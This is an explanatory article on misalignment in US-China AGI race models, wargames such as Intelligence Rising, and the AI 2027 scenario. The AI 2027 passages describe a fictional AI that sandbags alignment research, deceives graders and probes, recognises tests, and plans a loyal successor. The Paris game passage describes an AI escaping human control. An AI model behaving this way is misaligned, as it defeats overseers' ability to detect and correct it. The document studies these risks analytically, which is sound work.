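# Misalignment in wargames and race scenarios of great-power AGI competition

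## What these exercises and scenarios are, and why misalignment matters in a race

Since about 2020, researchers, think tanks and government officials have rehearsed a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some hold games in which people play presidents, company heads or rival governments, and others write out a possible future step by step. The central question in many of these exercises is who has won if the first country to build AGI cannot control it.

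Discussions of the race often skip that question. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both and argues that such a race carries a danger older arms races did not. A state that falls behind in missiles, or stumbles into a war over them, loses to another state, but one that loses control of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) may lose the top place to the AI itself.

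### The terms

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its developers or owners intended. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), observes that developers find it increasingly easy to make systems that know what people want, but that making them care about it is harder. Even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as advancing mathematics, might break out of its computer network so that nobody could interfere with its work.

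Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, contain or shut down an AI system. It often accompanies misalignment, but either can occur without the other. If developers catch a misaligned model and switch it off, they have kept control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that malfunctions could cause people to lose control of an AI even if somebody had solved alignment.

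In what follows, the leader is the state, or the company within it, whose AI is the most capable at that point in the game or story. The leader hopes for a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* that this requires somebody to remain in control of the AI, a condition that enthusiasts for racing tend to skip. A country that has lost control of its AI therefore has no decisive advantage, however far ahead its technology is.

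A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion game in which people play officials, companies or other actors in an unfolding crisis. Writers on AI use "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" more or less interchangeably, but military usage is stricter. Under NATO's handbook, a wargame must have players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. The British defence wargaming team DEWH places tabletop exercises partway along a spectrum from guided discussion to full adversarial wargame.

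An inject is new information that the organisers give the players partway through, e.g. a memo reporting that the newest model has lied to its testers. Adjudication is the process of deciding what the players' moves lead to, using rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement. If the player acting as president orders a shutdown, someone has to decide whether it works. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence that resists shutdown, so the facilitator's answer is a guess, and the rest of the game may depend on it.

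A scenario is a written, step-by-step account of a possible future, meant as a forecast, a warning or a recommendation. *AI 2027* is the best known. Scenario writers make every choice, including the leader's choice to keep going. In an exercise, the organisers may still decide whether the AI is misaligned, but the players decide what to do about it. This difference affects how much either can prove.

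### Three degrees of lost control

Loss-of-control scenarios range from a wiped database to the end of humanity. To classify them, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 such scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then sorted events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

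The lowest degree is deviation, where an AI departs from human intent but does limited harm and people can contain it fairly easily. They give two real examples. A coding agent deleted a company's production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They set the upper limit for deviation at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure from a 2011 US assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. They do not count events this small as loss of control proper.

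Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may require great sacrifice. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. Recovery is slow even after people take the machines offline. The other four scenarios involve strict loss of control, which is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, the standard example being human extinction.

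The scale has two axes but in effect only one, because Stix and colleagues had no separate way to measure persistence and used the same damage estimate for both. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. That omission matters in a contest between states, because a government that an AI has quietly displaced has lost the race even if nobody has died. The degrees are still useful for telling cases apart, since officials can practise recovering from bounded loss of control but can only practise avoiding the strict kind.

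There may also be no clear moment when humans lose control of AI. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also describes it as likely to emerge gradually. A game that must finish in a few hours may have to compress that slow process into one alarming inject.

### Why a leader might race despite the risk

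A leader who takes misalignment seriously may still have reason to keep racing. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the pattern.

Suppose the leader values winning with an aligned AI at 100, a joint slowdown that ends well at 80, and a rival's win with an aligned AI at 40. In this example, misalignment always leads to loss of control, which is worth 0 no matter who built the AI. Any racer's AI is misaligned with probability *p*. An AI developed under a joint slowdown is misaligned with probability 0.05, so the slowdown has an expected value of 0.95 × 80 = 76. The leader wins if it races, but the rival wins if the leader slows down alone.

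| Probability *p* | Race: 100(1−*p*) | Slow down alone: 40(1−*p*) | Joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.24 | 76 | 30.4 | 76 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 76 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 76 |

Racing beats slowing down alone at every *p* below 1. Even a leader who thinks its AI is 90% likely to be misaligned does better by racing, because the rival's AI is just as likely to fail and the disaster would affect the leader too. A joint slowdown beats racing once *p* exceeds 0.24, so the leader then wants an agreement and has to worry only about whether the rival will honour it. Below 0.24, the leader would be tempted to break an agreement even if it fully trusted the rival to keep it.

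This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the rival's AI is as dangerous as the leader's. If the rival would instead slow down once it had no close competitor, and reduce its own risk to 0.05, then slowing down unilaterally would be worth 38 to the leader and would beat racing whenever *p* exceeded 0.62. A leader's view of how careful its rival would be can therefore matter as much as its view of its own AI.

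The gap between the racer's risk and the risk under a slowdown is also an assumption, though some evidence supports it. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which it might relax its safeguards if competitors did. He added that companies had once held finished models back for many months, whereas outside testing now lasted days or weeks, though he allowed that better safety procedures could explain part of that change. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, argues that a long, secretive approach to AGI leaves governments guessing about each other, and that a faster and more open one might be more stable. Her concern is mainly war by miscalculation, so her argument gives little reason to lower *p*.

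### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, present a more general version in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define AGI as technology that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military-relevant tasks, and assume that it marks a sharp break with existing AI. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI; it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a loss *c*, which covers uncontrolled AI, misuse and great-power conflict.

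One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1−*x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1−*x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

When the rival accelerates, a country loses *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect the choice and accelerating is the better reply. When the rival keeps to baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5−*x*)(*A*−*B*) but loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes, both at baseline or both accelerating, and the first is better for each. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2 (again, invented numbers), the countries escape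 the dilemma only when *c* exceeds 18.

Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose again each round, collecting smaller returns until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady returns from cooperating then count for more. As AGI gets closer, those returns count for less, and the choice again depends mainly on the prize and the catastrophe.

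The result depends on several assumptions. The most important for misalignment is that the first country collects *A* in full even if its AGI is out of control, and only then subtracts *c*. In the invented example above, by contrast, losing control destroys the prize. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they treat reward and risk as independent, and that linking them could change the countries' strategies. They also hold *c* fixed whether one country accelerates or two. If a second racer made catastrophe much more likely, holding back could be the better choice even against a rival that was already racing. Finally, they assume that both countries see the risks the same way, but in practice the worrying test results may be known to only one company.

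Authors disagree about whether the real race is a coordination problem. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is, and call it a trust dilemma. In their illustration, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, with both outcomes equally bad. These figures favour building, but holding back becomes the better choice if the United States believes the chance of China building is below 10%. Their argument therefore depends heavily on trust and verification.

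How much the winner would gain is just as contested. James Fearon, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a competitor that is behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Either point narrows the gap between *A* and *B* and so weakens the reason to race. But a government that believes the gains are large will act on that belief, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies another pressure to race, which is that defeat by a rival looks immediate while misalignment lies in the future.

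RAND's model also assumes that the two countries are identical, unlike real leaders and laggards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one country a head start and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some cases, the leader then prefers to pause while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing firms, faster progress in safety research favours a slower pace but doesn't rule out the outcome in which everybody races. In a later RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China start out sabotaging each other, but adding cumulative risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

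### What to ask of each case

In all these models, the players know the odds and can choose what to do. In an exercise or scenario, they may lack either the knowledge or the choice, so three questions are worth asking about each case.

The organiser of a wargame may stipulate that the AI is misaligned, leave it to chance, or let a player decide what the AI wants. If misalignment was certain from the start, its appearance in the game is not evidence of how likely it is in the real world.

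Some actors in a race may not know about the misalignment. A company may have evidence that its government has not seen, or a government may know of the problem when its rival does not. A leader who has never heard of the problem acts as if *p* were zero, so their decision to continue shows little about their appetite for risk.

The leader in a race may have a working off switch but be unwilling to use it because a rival is close behind. Or it may order a shutdown and find that the AI has already made itself impossible to shut down, in which case the payoffs of stopping or continuing no longer matter.

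## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build very advanced AI. The organisers don't decide beforehand that the AI is misaligned. Teams can make it safer by assigning researchers to safety work, and at the end the facilitator usually rolls dice to decide whether they did enough. Its designers have published a study of 43 games and describe it as the first to report results from using games to explore the future of AI.

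### From a role-play for three to a board game

The idea for the game came in 2017, when Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page acted out how AI might develop, and according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* the session "did not end well". Avin also managed a project that added superintelligence to the video game Civilization V. CSER explains that players of that version who invest too little in safety research can lose the whole game at once to a rogue superintelligence. Intelligence Rising uses a more elaborate version of this rule.

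Avin (2024) explains in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* why he chose role-play. He says that surveys of experts show what people believe but not why, and that experts who write books about the future of AI tend to predict badly. Role-play lets experts and others work through a possible future together, though he warns that it depends heavily on the facilitator and on what the participants know.

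The early games had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 events with three to 70 participants each. One game in Cambridge ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and press reports that somebody had built AGI. The confidence of the press's sources that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

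The original format allowed so much freedom that the designers found it hard to see patterns from one game to the next. In 2019 they built a structured version with fixed teams and a set path of research, and in 2020 they made an online version because of the pandemic. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022.

### How a session runs

The standard game has four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A full session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), though organisers can shorten it to about three. Players play four to six rounds, each representing two years.

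According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers' introductory slides for players, each team takes two policy actions per round, at least one of them public, and assigns all its AI researchers (called "talent" in the game) to projects. Teams may negotiate first, but they commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's. A team can also keep its research secret, in which case the facilitator tells only that team the result.

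Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. A government might use cyber power to steal a company's research, and a company might use soft power to fight off a regulation. The facilitator resolves these moves by rolling six-sided dice, and a five or a six is a success. Research also raises the scores. For example, a general language model earns a team an extra unit of talent, and automated propaganda adds soft power. These gains give a leading team more resources to extend its lead.

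New AI products also cause trouble, which lowers a shared global stability score that starts at 7 out of 10. A US election takes place every second round, and the facilitator decides it with dice after taking into account factors such as the economy and civil unrest.

A team can win by holding a lead of three points in any one score for a full turn, which is the game's version of a decisive advantage, or by safely developing the most advanced AI on the board. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if somebody develops that AI without enough safety work. The slides list no shared victory. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) calls the game implicitly zero-sum. Everyone can lose together, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum, but its victory conditions do reward teams for beating each other.

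### How the rules treat safety

Research follows a technology tree with four levels. The top level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The two kinds of system that qualify are AGI and comprehensive AI services. In this game, AGI has the narrower meaning of an agent that pursues its own goals, while comprehensive AI services are a collection of specialised systems that together can do what an AGI could.

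Safety technologies are separate entries on the tree, and a team gets them by assigning talent that then can't work on anything else that round. In the 2019 version, each unit of talent gave a project one die. If a team has six units and needs one success to complete the next step towards transformative AI, assigning all six to that step gives it about a 91% chance. Moving three of them to safety lowers the chance to about 70%. The team also forgoes any products, money or extra talent those three units might have brought in, while its rivals keep advancing.

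Safety research can benefit everyone, since a team may publish its results and others can use them without having paid for the work. Companies in the game often try to persuade governments to fund this research, or at least to make their competitors share the cost.

When a team is ready to deploy transformative AI, the facilitator nearly always asks whether it would rather wait. If the team goes ahead, the facilitator makes a safety check, usually with dice. The safety technologies players have developed affect the result, but the facilitator also has some discretion over how safe the system is, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't all use it the same way.

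If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one failure ruins the outcome for everyone. If each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the overall risk is 20% with one team deploying, 36% with two, and 49% with three. RAND's prisoner's dilemma model, by contrast, kept the expected loss the same whether one country accelerated or both did. In Intelligence Rising, a second racer adds danger, so a team has more reason to hold back when it can't stop a rival from deploying and its own system would only add another roll.

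All the players know that unsafe AI can end the game, whereas a real government might not recognise the general danger. The leader can stop any time before deployment, but after that the game is normally over and the facilitator narrates what follows. Players therefore practise deciding whether to take the risk, but get little practice at correcting or shutting down an AI that has gone wrong.

### A game in Paris

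TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* follows one session of the game, which ended in human extinction, from its first hour. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University and one of the game's creators, moderated it.

About an hour into the game, in the simulated year 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, home to the most advanced chip factories. Both sides believed that reaching AGI first would bring immense power and wealth, and each feared what the other would do with it.

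A run of research successes then put human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team had assigned resources to safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned them that, on this course, AI would eventually cause a catastrophe if a war didn't come first. He said they might still have a chance if they found a way to work together.

The teams kept racing. Each distrusted the others and preferred to spend on capability, since safety research was slow and expensive. In 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The AI began improving itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with a new kind of nanotechnology. This is strict loss of control on the scale Stix and colleagues use.

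Alignment came up before the end of the game, but mainly because the moderator raised it. The team that deployed the model knew it might be unsafe and accepted the risk, though it is unclear from TIME's account how large they thought the risk was. They may have thought a rival was about to do the same. They may also have wanted to see what would happen, since deploying an unsafe model in a game does no real harm.

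The details of the extinction are weaker evidence than the decision to deploy. TIME notes that the people behind Intelligence Rising expect powerful AI soon, think it very likely to be dangerous, and have built these views into the rules. Gruetzemacher openly said he wanted to convey urgency and hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

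### What happened across the 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024, that totaled almost 200 hours. The Paris game is not among them. Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox ran the games, sometimes together. The groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and elsewhere, and usually had eight to 12 players. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and had between 20 and 60 players. At least 39 games included some players who worked on AI development or governance, or were training to.

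Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count of how many games ended in a safety failure, a war or a good outcome. They do indicate roughly how often some things happened along the way:

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| A team ready to deploy transformative AI waited because of safety concerns | Never |
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments competed directly, often by nationalising companies | A large minority of games |
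| The runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner | Quite a few games |
| China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly | A few games |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | A few games |

The wording is too imprecise to show more exactly how often the losing bloc turned to military action. An earlier version of the study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), says this happened "often", while the journal version says it happened in "quite a few games".

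The first row of the table matters most for misalignment. Ignorance can't explain it, because of who the players were and because the facilitator had offered them the choice. It also fits what Avin and colleagues had noticed by 2019, that players in almost every game kept pursuing more advanced AI even after earlier advances had proved risky.

One explanation is that waiting brings little safety if a rival is about to deploy something just as dangerous. But the game also encourages recklessness, because players who know the session is nearly over gain little from extra time, and nobody has to live with the result. So the finding is good evidence that people who understand the danger can talk themselves into deploying under competitive pressure, but much weaker evidence of how often a real president or chief executive would.

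Players did sometimes pause before anyone had built AGI or its equivalent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often led to better endings because it left time to check that the AI was safe, though they suspect that such caution is less realistic. Players seem to have been able to hold back while AGI was some way off, but not once a team had it. This resembles RAND's repeated model, where cooperation gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

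Companies were the least careful players. They spent a lot of time telling governments how much safety mattered, then neglected it in their own research until the end, when they rushed to fill the gaps. In almost every game somebody promoted safety, out of conviction or to gain soft power, but this didn't guarantee a good ending.

Agreements rarely held. When parties signed a treaty to slow down, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if they had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with many researchers cheated. In one typical move, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. Treaties that players drafted hurriedly near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting within minutes. Prospects were best when players had recognised the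 problem early, built trust and arranged serious verification. Even then, the facilitator typically rolled a die to decide the outcome.

Theft did as much damage as cheating. Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or the secrets behind its training was among the most common events in the games, and the victims often didn't expect it. Late in the game, it was surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI and the other in cyber power. A successful theft on the last turn could then leave both blocs able to deploy, so the world had to survive two safety checks instead of one. Teams could also build up cyber power in secret, which may be why the facilitators found it more destabilising than a visible military build-up.

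Safe AI could also lead to war. In some games, a state that was falling behind attacked because it thought the leading company was being careless. In others, the leader had done excellent safety work, but its rival attacked anyway because it feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on everyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that rivals need a guarantee in advance that whoever wins will leave the others their independence, though they admit that it would be hard to make such a promise binding on a country that had just acquired transformative AI.

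Crises had mixed effects. Global stability commonly fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, as governments reacted to the previous generation of AI while companies built the next. An invasion of Taiwan slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and left the two sides trusting each other even less. But Avin and colleagues had found that teams cooperated more readily after a major accident, or when they could all see an unsafe technology nearing completion. Governments that acted firmly on safety early on sometimes lost interest later, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that only a serious warning would regain their attention.

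The facilitators also saw players on the Chinese team give aligned AI more priority than one might expect, and at least as much as players on the American team did. They say they have become more accepting over the years of China winning, provided Western states keep their autonomy. But most of the games took place in Europe or the United States, and many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, so the Chinese team's play mostly reflects how Western players imagine Beijing. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted cooperation on AI, but this result also calls for caution, because players varied a good deal in how they portrayed the new president, and even Americans struggled to switch from playing one party to the other.

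### How much the study can support

The study is based on what three facilitators remembered of the games. They were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43 (40%). For about a quarter of the games, they had also written a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of the forms that facilitator had filled in. The three then separately listed their answers to a set of questions, and Saeri led a session in which they grouped the answers into themes.

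This procedure partly protects against one confident person dominating the discussion. But it can't recover what nobody wrote down, and some of the games were years old by then. Dramatic endings are also easier to remember than dull ones. The claim that no team ever delayed deployment is more reliable than most, because the facilitators asked players about this directly in nearly every game and a refusal would have been memorable.

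A deeper problem, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, is that the facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and could unintentionally steer a story. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and shared lessons throughout, so their observations are not independent. The players tended to be young, educated and fairly well off, and many already moved in circles concerned with AI risk.

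Avin and colleagues defend the game by citing research in which people who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in those positions. This supports paying attention to how players bargain, cheat and panic. The research doesn't apply to the safety check, which doesn't model a human decision. The facilitator and the dice determine its result, so the 43 games provide no evidence of how likely a real AGI is to be misaligned.

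The game also concentrates on giant companies, although start-ups have built many of the leading AI systems. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to keep the game's world familiar and partly to challenge players' assumptions. They were dismayed when the real pace turned out closer to the game's than to their forecasts. The game's timing now looks more realistic than it did in 2019, but that doesn't show that the other rules are realistic.

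Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like teams in other parts of the world to build and run their own games and compare results. They also suggest narrower exercises on particular risks and longer ones with more actors. Separate research using surveys and interviews is meant to test what players learn, since the study reports only the facilitators' impressions.

They want governments to cooperate on safety early, back binding agreements with technical verification, and consider strict regulation before scientists agree on how large the danger is. They also recommend that governments prepare options for nationalising AI companies well before a crisis. Players cheated repeatedly, which supports the case for verification. The case for nationalisation is weaker, because it depends on the facilitators' impression that Chinese teams coordinated more easily once the state controlled its companies,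 and a facilitator decided how hard nationalisation was in each country.

Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring the game to Washington, particularly to members of the Trump administration. The Biden administration had tried something similar. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a classified planning process for the possible arrival of AGI, in which officials met in the White House Situation Room and played American and Chinese moves against each other. He would not say how those exercises ended.

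## AI 2027: a race ending in which the leader loses control

In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll usually determined whether the most advanced AI was safe. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) decided this themselves. In their scenario, an American company has reason to suspect that its best AI is working against it, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The scenario has two endings. In the race ending, the company keeps using the AI, and humanity is extinct by the end of 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company stops using the AI and builds a replacement, and a small group of people keeps control.

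### How they wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the whole draft and started again, and did this many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

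This method produced the race ending. The slowdown branch came afterwards, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The race ending is therefore AI 2027's guess at what would happen, while the slowdown ending is its guess at how people might still keep control after such a bad start. AI 2027 recommends neither as a plan, though it considers slowing down the better choice.

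AI 2027 claims less precision than its title suggests. When it was published, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI goes within a single year from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating people at every kind of task. The writers thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

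### A two-month lead

OpenBrain is a fictional American company that represents whichever real one is ahead, and DeepCent is its Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain focuses on AIs that speed up AI research, so each model helps build the next. A 50-fold speed-up means the company improves its methods as much in one week as human researchers alone would in 50 weeks.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Research speed-up | DeepCent's position |
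|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | About six months behind by mid-2026 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Gets a stolen copy of Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Getting the stolen model to run well |
| August 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 25 | Two months behind, with a speed-up of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Still two months behind |

In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its government starts merging the country's AI researchers into one group led by DeepCent and builds a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Its spies think they could steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so the leadership decides to wait for a better model than Agent-1. In February 2027, the spies use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2 in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates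 with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks.

China has stolen a model but lacks the computers to exploit it. By August, OpenBrain alone has 20% of the world's AI computing power and American companies together have 70%, while China has 10%. Beijing would like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. Officials in Washington ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system.

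When research runs 50 times faster than usual, a two-month lead is worth about eight years of ordinary research. This makes the lead seem extremely valuable to those who have it, but it also means a mistake can have far-reaching effects before anyone understands it.

### How Agent-4 acquires the wrong goals

OpenBrain sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Spec, but it cannot write those principles directly into a model. It can only reward good behaviour and hope the right motives come with it.

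Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that training goes well at first. A model that has only learned to predict text is harmless, and training it as an assistant gives it a stable identity as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. Problems start when training rewards it for completing long, difficult tasks, because honesty sometimes lowers its score. This may loosen its concept of honesty, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie, or it may lead the model to put helpfulness ahead of honesty when the two conflict.

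Training also turns some of the model's methods into goals. At first the model gathers information, acquires resources and impresses people because this helps it assist them. Reasoning back to that purpose every time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and the model then pursues these things for their own sake.

In this way, Agent-3 becomes misaligned but not hostile. It tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which isn't always what is good. During honesty training, the researchers catch it in fewer and fewer lies, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. As a hypothetical example, if it lies in 10% of its reports and they catch half of the lies, they see lies in 5% of reports. If that figure later drops to 1%, the model may be lying in 2% of its reports and getting caught half the time, or still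 lying in 10% and getting caught a tenth of the time. Both models would get the same reward, so the training can't favour the more honest one.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more of this training. Agent-3 helps grade it, but Agent-4 is smarter and knows what will look good to the grader. Since Agent-3, OpenBrain's models have thought in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that carry far more information than words, and even Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's version. Agent-4 ends up with a jumble of drives, such as writing working code, advancing AI research, and gaining knowledge and power. It sees the Spec much as a chief executive might see tiresome regulations. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, but the 300,000 copies together try to protect and enlarge the group, as companies do.

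Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as one specific hypothesis and say that researchers have reached no consensus about what goals such systems would have. In their version, Agent-4 does not care what people want, though they think it quite plausible that it would care somewhat. They cite real cases of models gaming their training. For instance, the phrase "let's hack" in a model's reasoning helped OpenAI researchers discover that it was cheating the system that graded it. Such cases support the early steps of the account much better than the last step, in which bad habits become a plan to capture the company.

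The AIs' unreadable reasoning is just as important to the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if the AIs that automate research still think mostly in honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story will be more optimistic.

### Why nobody can prove it

Agent-4 has no immediate reason to rebel, because OpenBrain will let it design its successor, Agent-5, if it keeps the company's trust. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. Meanwhile, it deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

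Agent-3 finds the first clue when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and they get better at some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been failing on purpose until the noise interfered. OpenBrain's probes, which monitor a model's internal activity for patterns associated with bad behaviour, also repeatedly detect signs that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Finally, the safety team builds deliberately misaligned models and finds that its methods can't reliably detect or correct the misalignment.

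Each clue has an innocent explanation. The probes often raise false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about takeover for its alignment research. Odd changes in performance are common in AI work. The deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain would probably miss a scheming AI, but not that Agent-4 is one. But they make Agent-4's good behaviour in tests almost worthless as evidence, since a schemer would behave well too. Agent-4 can recognise the tests because they are shorter and simpler than its real work.

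The researchers have good grounds for suspicion but no proof. OpenBrain's general attitude had been that its methods seemed to work and that doubters had to make the case against them, so inconclusive evidence favours carrying on. The researchers also do better in this story than they might have, since Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 at all.

### The committee votes

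The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent model, even if it is less capable. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits and demand a pause, which China supports. The White House also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

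The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They add that slowing down would give up the lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. Some also argue that Agent-4 can't do much harm on secure computers with Agent-3 watching it. The chief executive feigns neutrality and suggests a compromise where work continues at almost full speed but Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring.

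The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 against it in the slowdown ending, a difference of two changed votes. The leaders in the race ending know about the danger and can probably still switch the AI off, so they are choosing to take the risk.

The committee also assumes that if China builds superintelligence first, China will control the future. But DeepCent's AI turns out to be misaligned in both endings, so Beijing could not have controlled it either. The committee is therefore comparing its own AI, which may be misaligned, with an imaginary Chinese AI that obeys orders. That doesn't make a pause by one side safe, because a Chinese AI that nobody controlled would threaten Americans too.

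### The race ending

OpenBrain adjusts the Spec and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. The warning signs go away because Agent-4 has become more careful, but the majority of the committee believes that it has dealt with the risk. The committee can't tell that the retraining failed, since the warning signs would also have gone away if it had worked.

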